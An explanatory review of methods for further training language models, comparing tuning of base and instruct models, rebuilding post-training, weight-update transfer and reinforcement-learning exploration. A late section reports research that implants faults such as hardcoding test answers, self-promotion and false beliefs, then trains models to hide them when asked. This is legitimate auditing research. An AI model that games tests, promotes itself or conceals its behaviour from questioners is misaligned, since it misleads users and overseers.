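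Lin and colleagues tested whether such a model is a good starting point for further tuning, using five checkpoints from the next-token training of OLMo 2 7B to stand in for successive model versions. They fine-tuned each on 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions, moved the resulting updates between versions, and fine-tuned again. Ordinary fine-tuning of the last checkpoint gave 75.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding an update from one of the other four checkpoints before fine-tuning gave between 77.2% and 78.8%, and accuracy also rose faster during training. On three kinds of problem outside the training data, they tested only one merged starting point, which did about as well as ordinary tuning.

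The gain is real but modest, and inherited skill may not be the cause. The updates came from mathematics tuning, apparently on the same data as the tuning that followed, so the merged models had in effect already benefited from those data once. The weakest merged models also gained the most. With the update from the earliest checkpoint, the model scored 19.6% before further tuning and 78.6% afterwards. With the update from the checkpoint nearest to the model, the scores were 77.1% and 77.2%. If the advantage came from skills the model already had, the version that started at 77.1% should have finished ahead. The experiment supports the idea that an earlier update can help later training, but it is weak evidence of how much a full instruct model would keep.

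### Whether instruct models explore enough in reinforcement learning

Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning have reason to be wary of starting from an instruct model, because post-training concentrates probability on fewer ways of replying, and reinforcement learning can reward only replies the model produces.

Entropy measures this spread. For a single token it is

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v),

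where the sum runs over every token v that could come next, and researchers average it over the tokens a model writes. On some of its mathematics prompts, the *Intern-S1* team measured 0.19 for a base start and 0.15 for an instruct start. If every token were a choice between two options, and the logarithms are natural ones, that would be the difference between a 95:5 split and a 96.5:3.5 split. The team's experience was that adjusting the settings of reinforcement learning can often make up a gap of this size, and it thought a large effect on final performance unlikely. The two models weren't a matched pair, though. The instruct model had gone through continued pre-training before fine-tuning and the base model had not, so the starting point may not account for the whole gap.

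Developers can adjust the clipping bound. Many reinforcement learning methods stop pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by this proportion in one update. With a bound of 0.28, a token at 1% gets no further push after 1.28%. Unusual choices therefore spread slowly, and a higher bound lets them spread faster. *Magistral* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes tests in which raising the bound maintained entropy while a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Rewarding entropy directly was less reliable, because entropy still fell when the data were all mathematics and grew out of control when they included code.

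Variety is not enough by itself, because a model also has to succeed sometimes. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several replies to each question, and reply i with score r_i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If all eight replies to a question score the same, no reply has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that question. This can happen when a narrow model gives the same answer eight times or a weak model fails eight times. If a base model solves a certain kind of problem on 2% of attempts, about 85% of its groups of eight will contain no success. For an instruct model that succeeds on 30% of attempts, about 6% of groups will contain none.

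*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified setting in which reinforcement learning finds the right procedure only if the starting model already chooses the correct step often enough. Otherwise, training can reinforce a faulty procedure that sometimes reaches the right answer.

*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) most directly tests the objection that instruct models explore too little. It compares base and instruct models from several families under the same reinforcement learning. The instruct models learned faster and finished modestly ahead, though the base models gradually narrowed the gap. If limited exploration held the instruct models back, it wasn't enough to erase their lead. However, the task was to infer what a user wants and answer accordingly,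 and broad exploration may matter more for difficult mathematics.

In another paired experiment, the models that started with higher entropy did worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares two base models with their lower-entropy supervised fine-tuned versions, using rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of checked answers. The Qwen base model's rewards had lost almost all their accuracy by step 200, while those of its fine-tuned version stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. The Llama base model failed by step 40, and its fine-tuned version improved for a while before it failed too. Rewards of this kind are unusually easy for a model to corrupt, so the rate of collapse may not carry over to training with checked answers, but the results do show that high initial entropy doesn't guarantee successful training.

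The objection applies more strongly to heavy task-specific tuning just before reinforcement learning. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns models that turn descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. Reinforcement learning failed on an instruction-tuned Llama model that had not first been tuned on the task, because its attempts were so uniformly poor that ranking them produced only noise. But a Qwen model without that tuning scored 0.928 for correct syntax, the highest in the study, including all the versions that had been tuned. A developer whose instruct model can already do the task passably may therefore do better to go straight to reinforcement learning.

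The way developers carry out supervised tuning also affects how much variety is left. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Qwen and Llama instruct models given a modified form of supervised tuning had higher entropy during reinforcement learning, and better final results, than those given the standard form. *ASTER* (2026), which studies models that reason with software tools, reports that supervised examples rich in tool use kept entropy higher throughout training than the alternatives, including one labelled "Zero". Starting entropy does not always predict how training will go. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter runs began with similar entropy and rewards, then diverged under the same GRPO training because their earlier supervised tuning had differed.

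A model can still become too narrow to recover. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes applying GRPO to checkpoints that earlier training had narrowed to different degrees. One checkpoint with an entropy of about 0.13 reached 14.8% on a coding benchmark, almost the 15.1% of a checkpoint from earlier in the same run. Another, at about 0.08, never regained useful exploration. These values come from one model on one kind of task, so they don't set a threshold for others. A developer can get a more useful warning by sampling several replies to each of a few hundred training questions and counting how many questions get both successes and failures. This takes far less compute than a failed training run.

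## The case for starting from the base model

Post-training teaches an instruct model to respond to a user. Unlike fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, next-token training on documents such as news articles or memos teaches the model to continue the text, and nothing in the loss favours answering a question, keeping to a word limit or declining a request. Post-training also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary prose, so part of the weight update goes towards recovering that skill, which may undo some of what post-training did. A base model already predicts prose well, so more of its update can go towards learning what is new in the documents.

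On this view, the order of training also matters. If post-training comes after the documents, the model practises answering, following instructions and refusing with the new material already in its weights, so post-training can correct whatever the documents disturbed. Post-training may also teach the model to mention the new material when a question calls for it and leave it out otherwise. Nutter and colleagues hold a version of this view. They suspect that training an instruct model on synthetic documents does damage by interfering with the post-training that made the model coherent, not because of a flaw in the documents or the training objective.

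### What raw documents do to an instruct model

In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (October 2024), an early test from Samsung Research, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B the same continued pre-training. They collected about 2 million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, to ensure the text was new to the models, and tested both versions after 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens.

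| Score (%) | Instruct, before | 100M | 500M | 1B | Base, before | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, every instruction in the prompt followed | 35.3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K, strict about answer format | 75.0 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 39.0 |
| GSM8K, lenient about answer format | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 49.6 | 47.1 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
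| Average of all tests | 62.9 | 60.3 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 51.4 |

After training on a billion tokens of documents, the instruct model had lost more than a third of its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Much of the other damage was also to the form of its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lost 20 points when the scoring required a particular format and 7 when it did not. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, but its score on a harder version fell 4 points. The documents weakened the assistant's habits more than its knowledge, which is roughly what the argument for the base model predicts.

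The base model's IFEval score held steady, but it was very low to begin with. Even after a billion tokens, the instruct model complied fully with more than twice as many IFEval prompts as the base model and had the higher average. Jindal and colleagues recommend continued pre-training of the base model followed by instruction tuning, but they did not run that instruction tuning. Instead, they restored the lost behaviour by adding the weight difference between the two published models, the same arithmetic used in update transfer. Their benchmarks did not test whether either model had learned anything from the news.

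The experiment therefore shows that training on raw documents harms an instruct model when no further post-training follows, but not how much better a rebuilt model would be. *Intern-S1* reports a small trial that started from both base and instruct models and applied supervised fine-tuning after the documents in each case. It found little difference between the two outside coding. The training that follows the documents may matter more than the choice of starting checkpoint.

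The damage also varies widely with the model and the method. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained two small instruct models on the documents that two sets of questions were based on, then asked them those questions. Their motivating example, a company assistant that must answer employees' questions about a newly published manual, is close to the help-desk firm's situation. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer.

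Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score fell from 34.7 to 0.2 after next-token training on 3,000 news articles with all its weights trainable. When the team trained a LoRA adapter instead, the score rose to 37.2. Full training on the same articles changed Qwen3-1.7B's score only from 28.7 to 28.8. Next-token training on the other set, built from 50 scientific papers, changed both models' scores by less than half a point. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so Llama's collapse could be due to one unlucky configuration.

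They also found that they could avoid it without a base model by turning the documents into short exchanges between a user and an assistant. In one version, the user gives a sentence with a phrase missing and the assistant supplies the phrase. In another, the user asks for the relations stated in a sentence, such as who did what to whom. Under full training on the news articles, Llama scored between 35.5 and 36.8 with these formats. Across both models and both sets of documents, the conversational formats beat ordinary next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons, though often narrowly.

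These results weaken the argument for the base model in the firm's case. A firm with a few thousand pages may be able to train a small adapter on an instruct model, or reformat the pages, without visibly harming the model. But overlap with a reference answer is a narrow test, and a model could pass it while getting worse at following a format or refusing dangerous requests.

### Four versions of one Qwen model

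Nutter and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the routes. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base to show concern for animal welfare and ran post-training themselves so that they could include a rebuilt model. They trained all of the weights rather than an adapter.

For the rebuilt model, the team mixed 39,989 synthetic documents, about 13.6 million tokens, with an equal number of tokens of educational web text. They trained the model on this mixture for one pass, then did supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples. Half were instruction-following conversations, a quarter concerned science and a quarter software engineering. They used no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

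The control, which the other two routes used as their instruct model, had the same training but with more web text in place of the synthetic documents, matched in length document by document. For direct tuning, the team trained it on the synthetic documents. For update transfer, it computed

θ_control + (θ_documents − θ_web),

where θ_documents and θ_web are the two base models after training on their respective mixtures and before any post-training. Subtracting θ_web removes the effect of the web text that both mixtures shared. In the table, "other abilities" is an average of two hard knowledge tests, instruction-following and tool use, and most figures are averages of two training runs.

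| | Control | Rebuilding | Update transfer | Direct tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| Other abilities | 38 | 39 | 42 | 38 |
| Expression of the value | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| Preference decisiveness | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

Rebuilding did the least damage on almost every measure, most clearly on the test of whether a model can tell real things from invented ones. All three trained models gave the entities invented in the synthetic documents a 94 or 95% probability of being real, against 53% for the control. The models differed more on unrelated made-up entities. Direct tuning produced a model that gave these a 61% probability of being real, and update transfer produced one that gave them 50%. The rebuilt model was only 5 points above the control, which the published figures imply was at about 29%. It had learned what the documents described without becoming much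 more likely to rate other invented entities as real, which is what a laboratory would want from post-training that follows the documents.

The rebuilt model also expressed the value least of the three. It scored 17 points above the control, compared with 37 for direct tuning and 43 for update transfer. Stronger learning tends to bring more damage, so the rebuilt model may be less damaged partly because the training had a weaker effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three models showed equal belief in the documents' entities, and update transfer produced the strongest behaviour with less damage than direct tuning. Still, nobody has shown that a rebuilt model could express the value as strongly as the others with as little damage as it has now. To test this, the team would have to add documents until the rebuilt model scored around 70 for expression, then repeat the tests.

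Post-training may have weakened the value. The rebuilt model was trained on 13.6 million tokens of synthetic documents and then on about 219 million tokens of chat, science and software, whereas the other two routes added the value after post-training was finished. A commercial laboratory's post-training is much larger and includes reinforcement learning, so the effect could be greater there. Nutter and colleagues list their short post-training as a limitation.

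The GSM8K scores need some caution. The rebuilt model beat the control by 10 points, although the two differed only in whether their training text covered animal welfare or ordinary educational topics. There is no obvious reason why text about animal welfare would improve arithmetic, so the gap may come from variation between runs or from how the models formatted their answers. The difference between 65% and 3% is far too large to explain this way, and the collapse appeared with both random seeds. But direct tuning lowered scores by at most 21 points on three easier multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge, so it may have stopped producing usable worked answers rather than lost the ability to do arithmetic.

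The base model was also trained on an equal mix of synthetic documents and web text, while direct tuning used the synthetic documents alone. Mixing in ordinary text is a common way to limit forgetting, so some of the harm from direct tuning may come from the missing web text. A fifth model, tuned directly on the full mixture, would have separated the effect of the missing web text from that of direct tuning itself.

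### What post-training has already cost

The evidence so far concerns what a developer's own training does to an instruct model. There is also reason to think that the model has lost something before the developer receives it. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, looked for this loss in 18 open models by partly undoing the publisher's post-training. Their method, partial adaptation, needs no training. It mixes the weights of the two published versions:

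θ_λ = θ_base + λ(θ_inst − θ_base).

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the instruct model, and the team tested both and every eighth in between. They ran each mixture on 21 established datasets, with tasks such as classifying text, picking out names and answering questions from a passage, and included worked examples in every prompt. They also measured how well the mixtures handled open-ended requests, by the share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model.

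On the 21 datasets, all 18 models did best with λ below 1, usually slightly above 0.5. For 17 of them, some mixture beat both published versions; the exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base model was best. Among the Llama models, the results changed from one generation to the next.

| | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Change in open-ended win rate against instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (λ = 2/8) | −16.6 points |
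| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (λ = 4/8) | −15.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 (λ = 5/8) | −5.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (λ = 5/8) | −0.9 points |

The gains are modest, and they are slightly overstated because the team chose the best of nine mixtures using the same datasets on which it measured the gains. Still, the pattern across all 18 models is hard to attribute to chance. Full-strength post-training made these models worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt, and partly removing it made open-ended replies worse in most of them.

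It is less clear that the instruct models had forgotten anything. İrsoy and colleagues point out that post-training encourages long, conversational replies, which don't suit tasks that call for one word or an exact phrase from a passage. That would be a problem with the form of the answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Verbosity is probably not the whole explanation, since the team scored some tasks by comparing the probabilities of listed answers, without having the model write a reply.

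The loss from post-training also seems to have shrunk. The base version beat the instruct version in half of the 18 pairs, including all four from Llama 2 and Llama 3, but in none of the five from Llama 3.1 to 3.3. A developer using a model from 2026 therefore can't assume that post-training degraded it as much as it degraded Llama 2.

This evidence gives limited support for rebuilding, because a rebuilt model also goes through post-training and may suffer the same loss. It is more relevant to a developer who wants to fine-tune the base model on a narrow task and use the result as it is, for instance to sort messages or extract company names from financial reports. An instruct model's conversational habits are of little use for such work and may interfere with it. Even there the support is indirect, because İrsoy and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models, and a few thousand training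 examples might remove the difference.

### What rebuilding takes

The usual objection to rebuilding is its cost, but the cost depends almost entirely on how good the post-training has to be. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the rule that Jindal and colleagues use. For the post-training in the Qwen experiment this gives

6 × 14 billion × 219 million ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

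An Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the job would take about 41 processor-hours. The model and its training state would need several processors, which a small firm could rent for a day. The examples came from three post-training collections that Nvidia has published. Two have open licences, but the published recipe lists no licence for the third, on software engineering, so a firm would need to check its terms before using it commercially.

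Publishers use far more computation. Jindal and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning for Llama 3 8B took 2,048 times as much as continued pre-training on 100 million tokens. Their estimate is probably too high, because they assume that each of 25 million examples fills the model's 8,192-token window. Examples in the Qwen recipe average about 1,250 tokens, and at that length the ratio would be nearer 300. Olmo 3's post-training took nine days on 1,024 processors, or about 221,000 processor-hours. That is thousands of times more than the Qwen recipe needed, although Olmo 3 is a larger model and the total includes repeated attempts.

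Larger models are more expensive to train, even before post-training begins. Nutter and colleagues wanted to extend their comparison to a 120-billion-parameter model for which another team had published mid-trained checkpoints. They could not afford to train more models at that scale, where mid-training alone had processed about a billion tokens on 88 Nvidia GH200 processors. Their comparison for that model therefore has no direct-tuning arm.

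A cheap recipe also produces a weaker assistant, which is a more serious objection than the cost. The control in the Qwen experiment had a normal start and no synthetic documents, yet it averaged only 38 on tests of other abilities. In a separate experiment on the same four kinds of test, the released Qwen3-14B scored 80.7, and still scored 75.1 after direct tuning on synthetic documents with a LoRA adapter. Preference decisiveness was also lowest in the rebuilt model, at 16, compared with 65 for the released model and 33 after direct tuning. The test settings may have differed between the two experiments, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they are very wide.

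On these figures, a developer who can manage only 200,000 examples of post-training would get a more capable assistant by fine-tuning the released instruct model, despite the damage, than by rebuilding from the base. The laboratory in the other example would run its own full post-training before release anyway, so rebuilding would add time between experiments without making the finished product worse.

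A rebuilt model will also refuse only as well as its new post-training teaches it to. The Qwen recipe has data for chat, science and software engineering, but no collection devoted to safety. A developer who copied it for a public product would have to add examples of requests to decline and harmless requests to answer, then test for harmful compliance and over-refusal.

Some publishers avoid this risk by not releasing the base model. Zhang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4 as a model released only in its post-trained form, and say that developers often withhold base models because of what a model without post-training might do.

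## The case for training the base model and adding the update to the instruct model

Fine-tuning the instruct model directly can degrade the results of the publisher's post-training, and rebuilding from the base model means doing post-training again. Update transfer avoids both problems by training only the base model and adding the resulting weight update to the instruct model. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

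The developer first trains the base model on the new data. Documents go into training as plain text. Conversations need a chat template, which a base model may lack, so Nutter and colleagues borrowed the instruct model's template when they trained a Qwen base model on conversations. After full training, the developer subtracts the old base weights from the new ones to get Δ_base. A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so it needs no subtraction. The last step is

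θ_new = θ_inst + αΔ_base,

where the strength α is normally 1, though the developer can raise or lower it without further training.

### What the addition assumes

The publisher's post-training changed the base weights by τ = θ_inst − θ_base. With α = 1, the finished weights are θ_base + Δ_base + τ, but this doesn't guarantee anything about the model's behaviour. The method assumes that Δ_base and τ, each learned separately from the original base model, will both still work when added together.

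Inside a single layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the assumption holds exactly, because (W + Δ + τ)x = Wx + Δx + τx. But τ also changes the earlier layers, so x no longer matches the inputs this layer had while the developer was training Δ. Let f be any one output of the model, such as the log-probability of a particular word. For small updates, the error from simply adding the two effects is about

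ΔᵀHτ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. Halving both updates roughly halves the effect of each but cuts this interaction to a quarter. Small updates are therefore safer to add, and two updates that change unrelated parts of the computation may hardly interact. Only experiments can show whether real updates are small and separate enough.

### From task vectors to grafting

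In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding the vector to a model can give it a skill, and subtracting it can remove one. Huang, Li and colleagues applied the idea to assistants in *Chat Vector* (2023). They trained the Llama 2 base model further on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between the weights of Llama 2's chat and base versions. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, this is equivalent to update transfer, in which the update from the Chinese training is added to the chat model.

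Jindal and colleagues call the same difference the instruction residual, and used it in 2024 to repair Llama 3 8B after training on recent news. The average scores on their benchmarks were:

| News tokens | Direct tuning | Update transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 60.3 | 63.1 |
| 500 million | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| 1 billion | 58.0 | 63.1 |

After the two longer runs, transfer scored 4 to 5 points higher than training the instruct model directly. The untouched instruct model had already scored 62.9, so almost all of that lead came from avoiding losses. On IFEval, the transferred model followed every instruction in 37.5% of prompts after a billion tokens, slightly more than the untouched model.

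One exception was GSM8K with strict answer-format rules, where the transferred model scored 49.5%, down from 75.0% and below the 55.4% from direct tuning. With lenient scoring, it still got 73.2%. The base model's strict score had also dropped during the news training while its lenient score barely moved, which suggests that the update carried a formatting fault into the instruct model.

Three later papers test the method. In May 2025, Wu and colleagues used question-and-answer examples. *GIFT* (Ruan, Du and colleagues, May 2026) changes how the base model learns from such examples. In September 2026, Nutter and colleagues used synthetic documents instead.

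### Shadow-FT's benchmark results

Wu and colleagues justify the addition by how little post-training changes the weights. They measure the gap between a base matrix W_B and an instruct matrix W_I as

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|),

summing over every entry. The value is 0 for identical matrices and averages 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the denominator counts both matrices, this means that the average change is about 3.2% of the average size of a weight. All the models they checked were below 0.05, and larger models had smaller gaps.

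A small σ helps keep the interaction between the updates small, but it is weak evidence that adding them is safe. A 3.2% change in weights is enough to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, so small changes can have large effects.

The benchmark results are better evidence. Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples and ran 19 benchmarks: seven in mathematics, three in coding and nine in knowledge and reasoning. They averaged the scores within each group, then across the groups. The table shows results for seven of their 13 language models, and each tuned score combines full training and LoRA.

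| Model | Untouched | Direct tuning | Update transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.5 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Transferring the base model's update to the instruct model raised the average score in all 13 cases, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Tuning the instruct model directly raised the average for six models and lowered it for seven, though two of those seven dropped by only about 0.1 points. Direct tuning did better than transfer on Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, so the paper's claim that transfer consistently outperforms direct tuning is slightly too strong.

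The averages combine losses that varied with the tuning method and the type of question. For Qwen-3-4B, direct tuning of all the weights lowered performance by only 0.6 points, while direct tuning with LoRA lowered it by 4.0. Almost half of the LoRA version's coding loss came from the code-execution questions in LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 41.8 to 13.1. A drop that steep on a single question type may partly reflect a change in answer format.

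Some of the gains also come mostly from a single test. With full training, transfer raised Qwen-3-14B's mathematics average by 3.1 points, and 2.9 of those came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition where the score doubled from 20% to 40%. Scores on the other six mathematics tests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a test of 30 problems is still narrow.

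Learning rate doesn't seem to explain the advantage, at least for the smallest Llama model. Wu and colleagues tried four rates for each adapter size and kept the best result, and transfer still scored higher at every size from rank 4 to rank 512. The strength of the update also didn't need careful tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics average rose from 56.2 with no update to 59.5 at full strength, and was still 57.9 at double strength.

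None of the 19 benchmarks measures instruction-following or refusals. A firm that chose transfer to preserve those qualities would have to test them itself.

### Whether the training examples were good enough

Direct tuning may have hurt some models because the examples were worse than what those models would have written. Wu and colleagues selected examples with high quality scores, but they didn't score the instruct models' own replies to the same requests. A model that learns to imitate weaker answers than its own should perform worse, even if its post-training is otherwise intact.

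Several of their results fit this explanation. The same examples lowered the scores of all three Qwen 3 models and raised the score of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the instruct model's loss on the examples started 22.6% higher than the base model's, meaning that it assigned the replies a lower probability. They interpret this as resistance from what the model learned in post-training. A model that had learned to answer differently, and perhaps better, would also start with a higher loss.

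Direct tuning worked well where the instruct model had more to learn. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 questions about charts to train models that accept images. Direct tuning raised the 11-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.1 to 74.4 on a chart benchmark, and transfer raised it to 74.1. Gemma-3-27B went from 41.9 to 60.3 with direct tuning and to 63.8 with transfer. These results show that an instruct model can learn readily from suitable examples. They don't show what other abilities the models lost, because the tests covered only the skill in the training data.

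Poor examples can't be the whole explanation, because transfer used the same examples and outperformed the untouched model. Transfer might, however, do less harm because the finished model imitates the examples less closely. When Nutter and colleagues transferred an update learned from conversations containing harmful advice, the model showed almost no misbehaviour until they multiplied the update by 2.5 or 3. They saw this weak effect only with conversational data, not with documents.

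This possibility matters to the help-desk firm because its data are conversational. A transferred model that still does well on general benchmarks may have learned little about the firm's products. The firm should compare the two methods on questions it kept out of training, and raise α if the transferred model hardly improves.

Wu and colleagues did find some learning of this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 medical reasoning examples and tested it on five sets of medical questions. The untouched instruct model averaged 32.2, tuning it directly gave 31.4, and adding the base model's update gave 34.9. The same training raised the base model's own average by only about half a point, so the update may have improved how the instruct model worked through questions more than its knowledge of medicine.

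Transfer also failed to help in one of the six tests of Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on code or mathematics. Transferring an update trained on LIMO, a small collection of mathematics problems, lowered Llama's mathematics average from 56.8 to 55.7, though direct tuning lowered it more, to 54.2.

### A second team's results, and a way to weight the examples

Ruan and colleagues, a separate team, tested Shadow-FT as a baseline for their own method. They trained four models on 2,000 mathematics problems, and one of the four separately on 10,000 medical questions. The scores are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks or three medical ones.

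| Model and subject | Untouched | Direct tuning | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Transfer beat direct tuning every time, which confirms the main comparison in Wu and colleagues' work. It was less reliably better than leaving the instruct model unchanged. Llama3.2-3B gained only 0.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B, by far the best of the four models at mathematics, lost 3.3 points.

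The losses from direct tuning look extreme for such a short run. With 2,000 examples in batches of 256, training updated the weights only about eight times, yet Llama's mathematics score nearly halved. Ruan and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and sampled the mathematics answers at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. They acknowledge that this setting exaggerates the effect of disturbing an instruct model. A lower learning rate, or sampling that favored likely words more strongly, might have narrowed the gap.

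GIFT uses the instruct model as a guide while the base model trains. Before training, the instruct model processes each example once, which gives the probability it assigns to each token of the reply:

q_t = p_inst(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the request and y_t is token t of the reply. The base model then trains with the usual loss on each token multiplied by q_t:

L = Σ_t q_t × [−log p_base(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})].

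A token that the instruct model gives a probability of 0.9 thus has 45 times the weight of one at 0.02. Ruan and colleagues argue that many low-probability tokens are stylistic choices that a good answer could make differently. Training on them teaches the model little about the task and may produce an update that fits the instruct model badly.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B removed part of the method to measure how much the guidance adds. Unweighted transfer scored 38.0. Weighting by the base model's own probabilities raised the score to 41.0, and weighting by the instruct model's raised it to 42.9. More than half of the improvement came from playing down improbable tokens, whichever model identified them, which gives some support to the suspicion that parts of the training examples were harmful. The ablation compares only transferred models, so it doesn't show whether weighting would also fix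 direct tuning.

This weighting could work against the help-desk firm. An instruct model gives a low probability to both unusual phrasing and product codes it has never seen, so GIFT would give less weight to both, even though the codes may be what the firm wants to teach. The medical results show that the method can improve factual answers, but the instruct model already had some medical knowledge.

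### Hidden behaviours

The laboratory's problem is closer to the one Nutter and colleagues studied, because their main experiments use synthetic documents. They gave Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B four behaviours from AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberate faults for researchers to detect. The behaviours are undue optimism in some contexts, writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the answers, self-promotion, and concern for animal welfare.

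Training had two stages. In the first, the models trained, either directly or by transfer, on documents that describe the behaviour. In the second, they trained on conversations that teach a model to hide the behaviour when a user asks about it. The table shows averages over the four behaviours after the first stage. "Separation" is the gap between a model's belief in real entities and in made-up ones.

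| | Qwen: untouched | Direct | Transfer | Llama: untouched | Direct | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Belief in documents' entities | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Other abilities | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Separation | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Preference decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

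Transfer preserved the models' preferences and their ability to tell what is real much better than fine-tuning the instruct model directly, but it did little to preserve other abilities. On Llama, both methods lowered scores for those other abilities by about 6 points, so transfer's only benefit there was in coherence.

The weaker behaviour under transfer may explain some of this advantage, particularly on Llama, but it doesn't explain all of it. On Qwen, the two methods produced about the same level of undue optimism (39.9 with transfer and 38.3 with direct tuning), but separation was 77.0 with transfer and 33.7 with direct tuning. On Llama, the closest match was self-promotion, which scored 47.7 with transfer and 58.0 with direct tuning, while preference decisiveness was 71.6 with transfer and 44.4 with direct tuning.

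Nutter and colleagues also reduced the damage to beliefs in a simpler way, by putting a marker at the start of every training document so that the model could associate the material with the marker. This lowered the directly tuned Qwen models' average belief in made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%, close to the 23.2% from transfer without the marker. Transfer with the marker gave 9.7%. But the marker also weakened the behaviour, by about 13 points for direct tuning and 10 for transfer. A laboratory without access to the base model could still use the marker.

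### False facts and a larger model

The false-facts experiment on Qwen3-14B gives a cleaner comparison because it matched the methods on how strongly the models believed the falsehoods. The five falsehoods included claims that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a programming textbook. Half of the training examples were synthetic documents, and the rest were ordinary pre-training text and instruction-following conversations.

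| | Untouched | Direct tuning, matched | Update transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false facts | 9.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Other abilities | 78.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 62.1 | 37.0 | 57.9 |
| Separation | 87.3 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Preference decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

Transferring the update preserved nearly everything the tests measured and produced about the same level of belief as direct tuning. The directly tuned model had degraded even though its training mixture included ordinary text and conversations. This weakens the idea that direct tuning does damage only when developers train on synthetic documents alone.

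Nutter and colleagues also matched the methods by scaling down the finished direct update instead of stopping training early. This worked better. The directly tuned model averaged about 71.6 on other abilities (calculated from four of the five facts), and its preference decisiveness was 39.9. Someone who has already tuned an instruct model too strongly can therefore recover some of the loss by reducing α, though transfer still did better.

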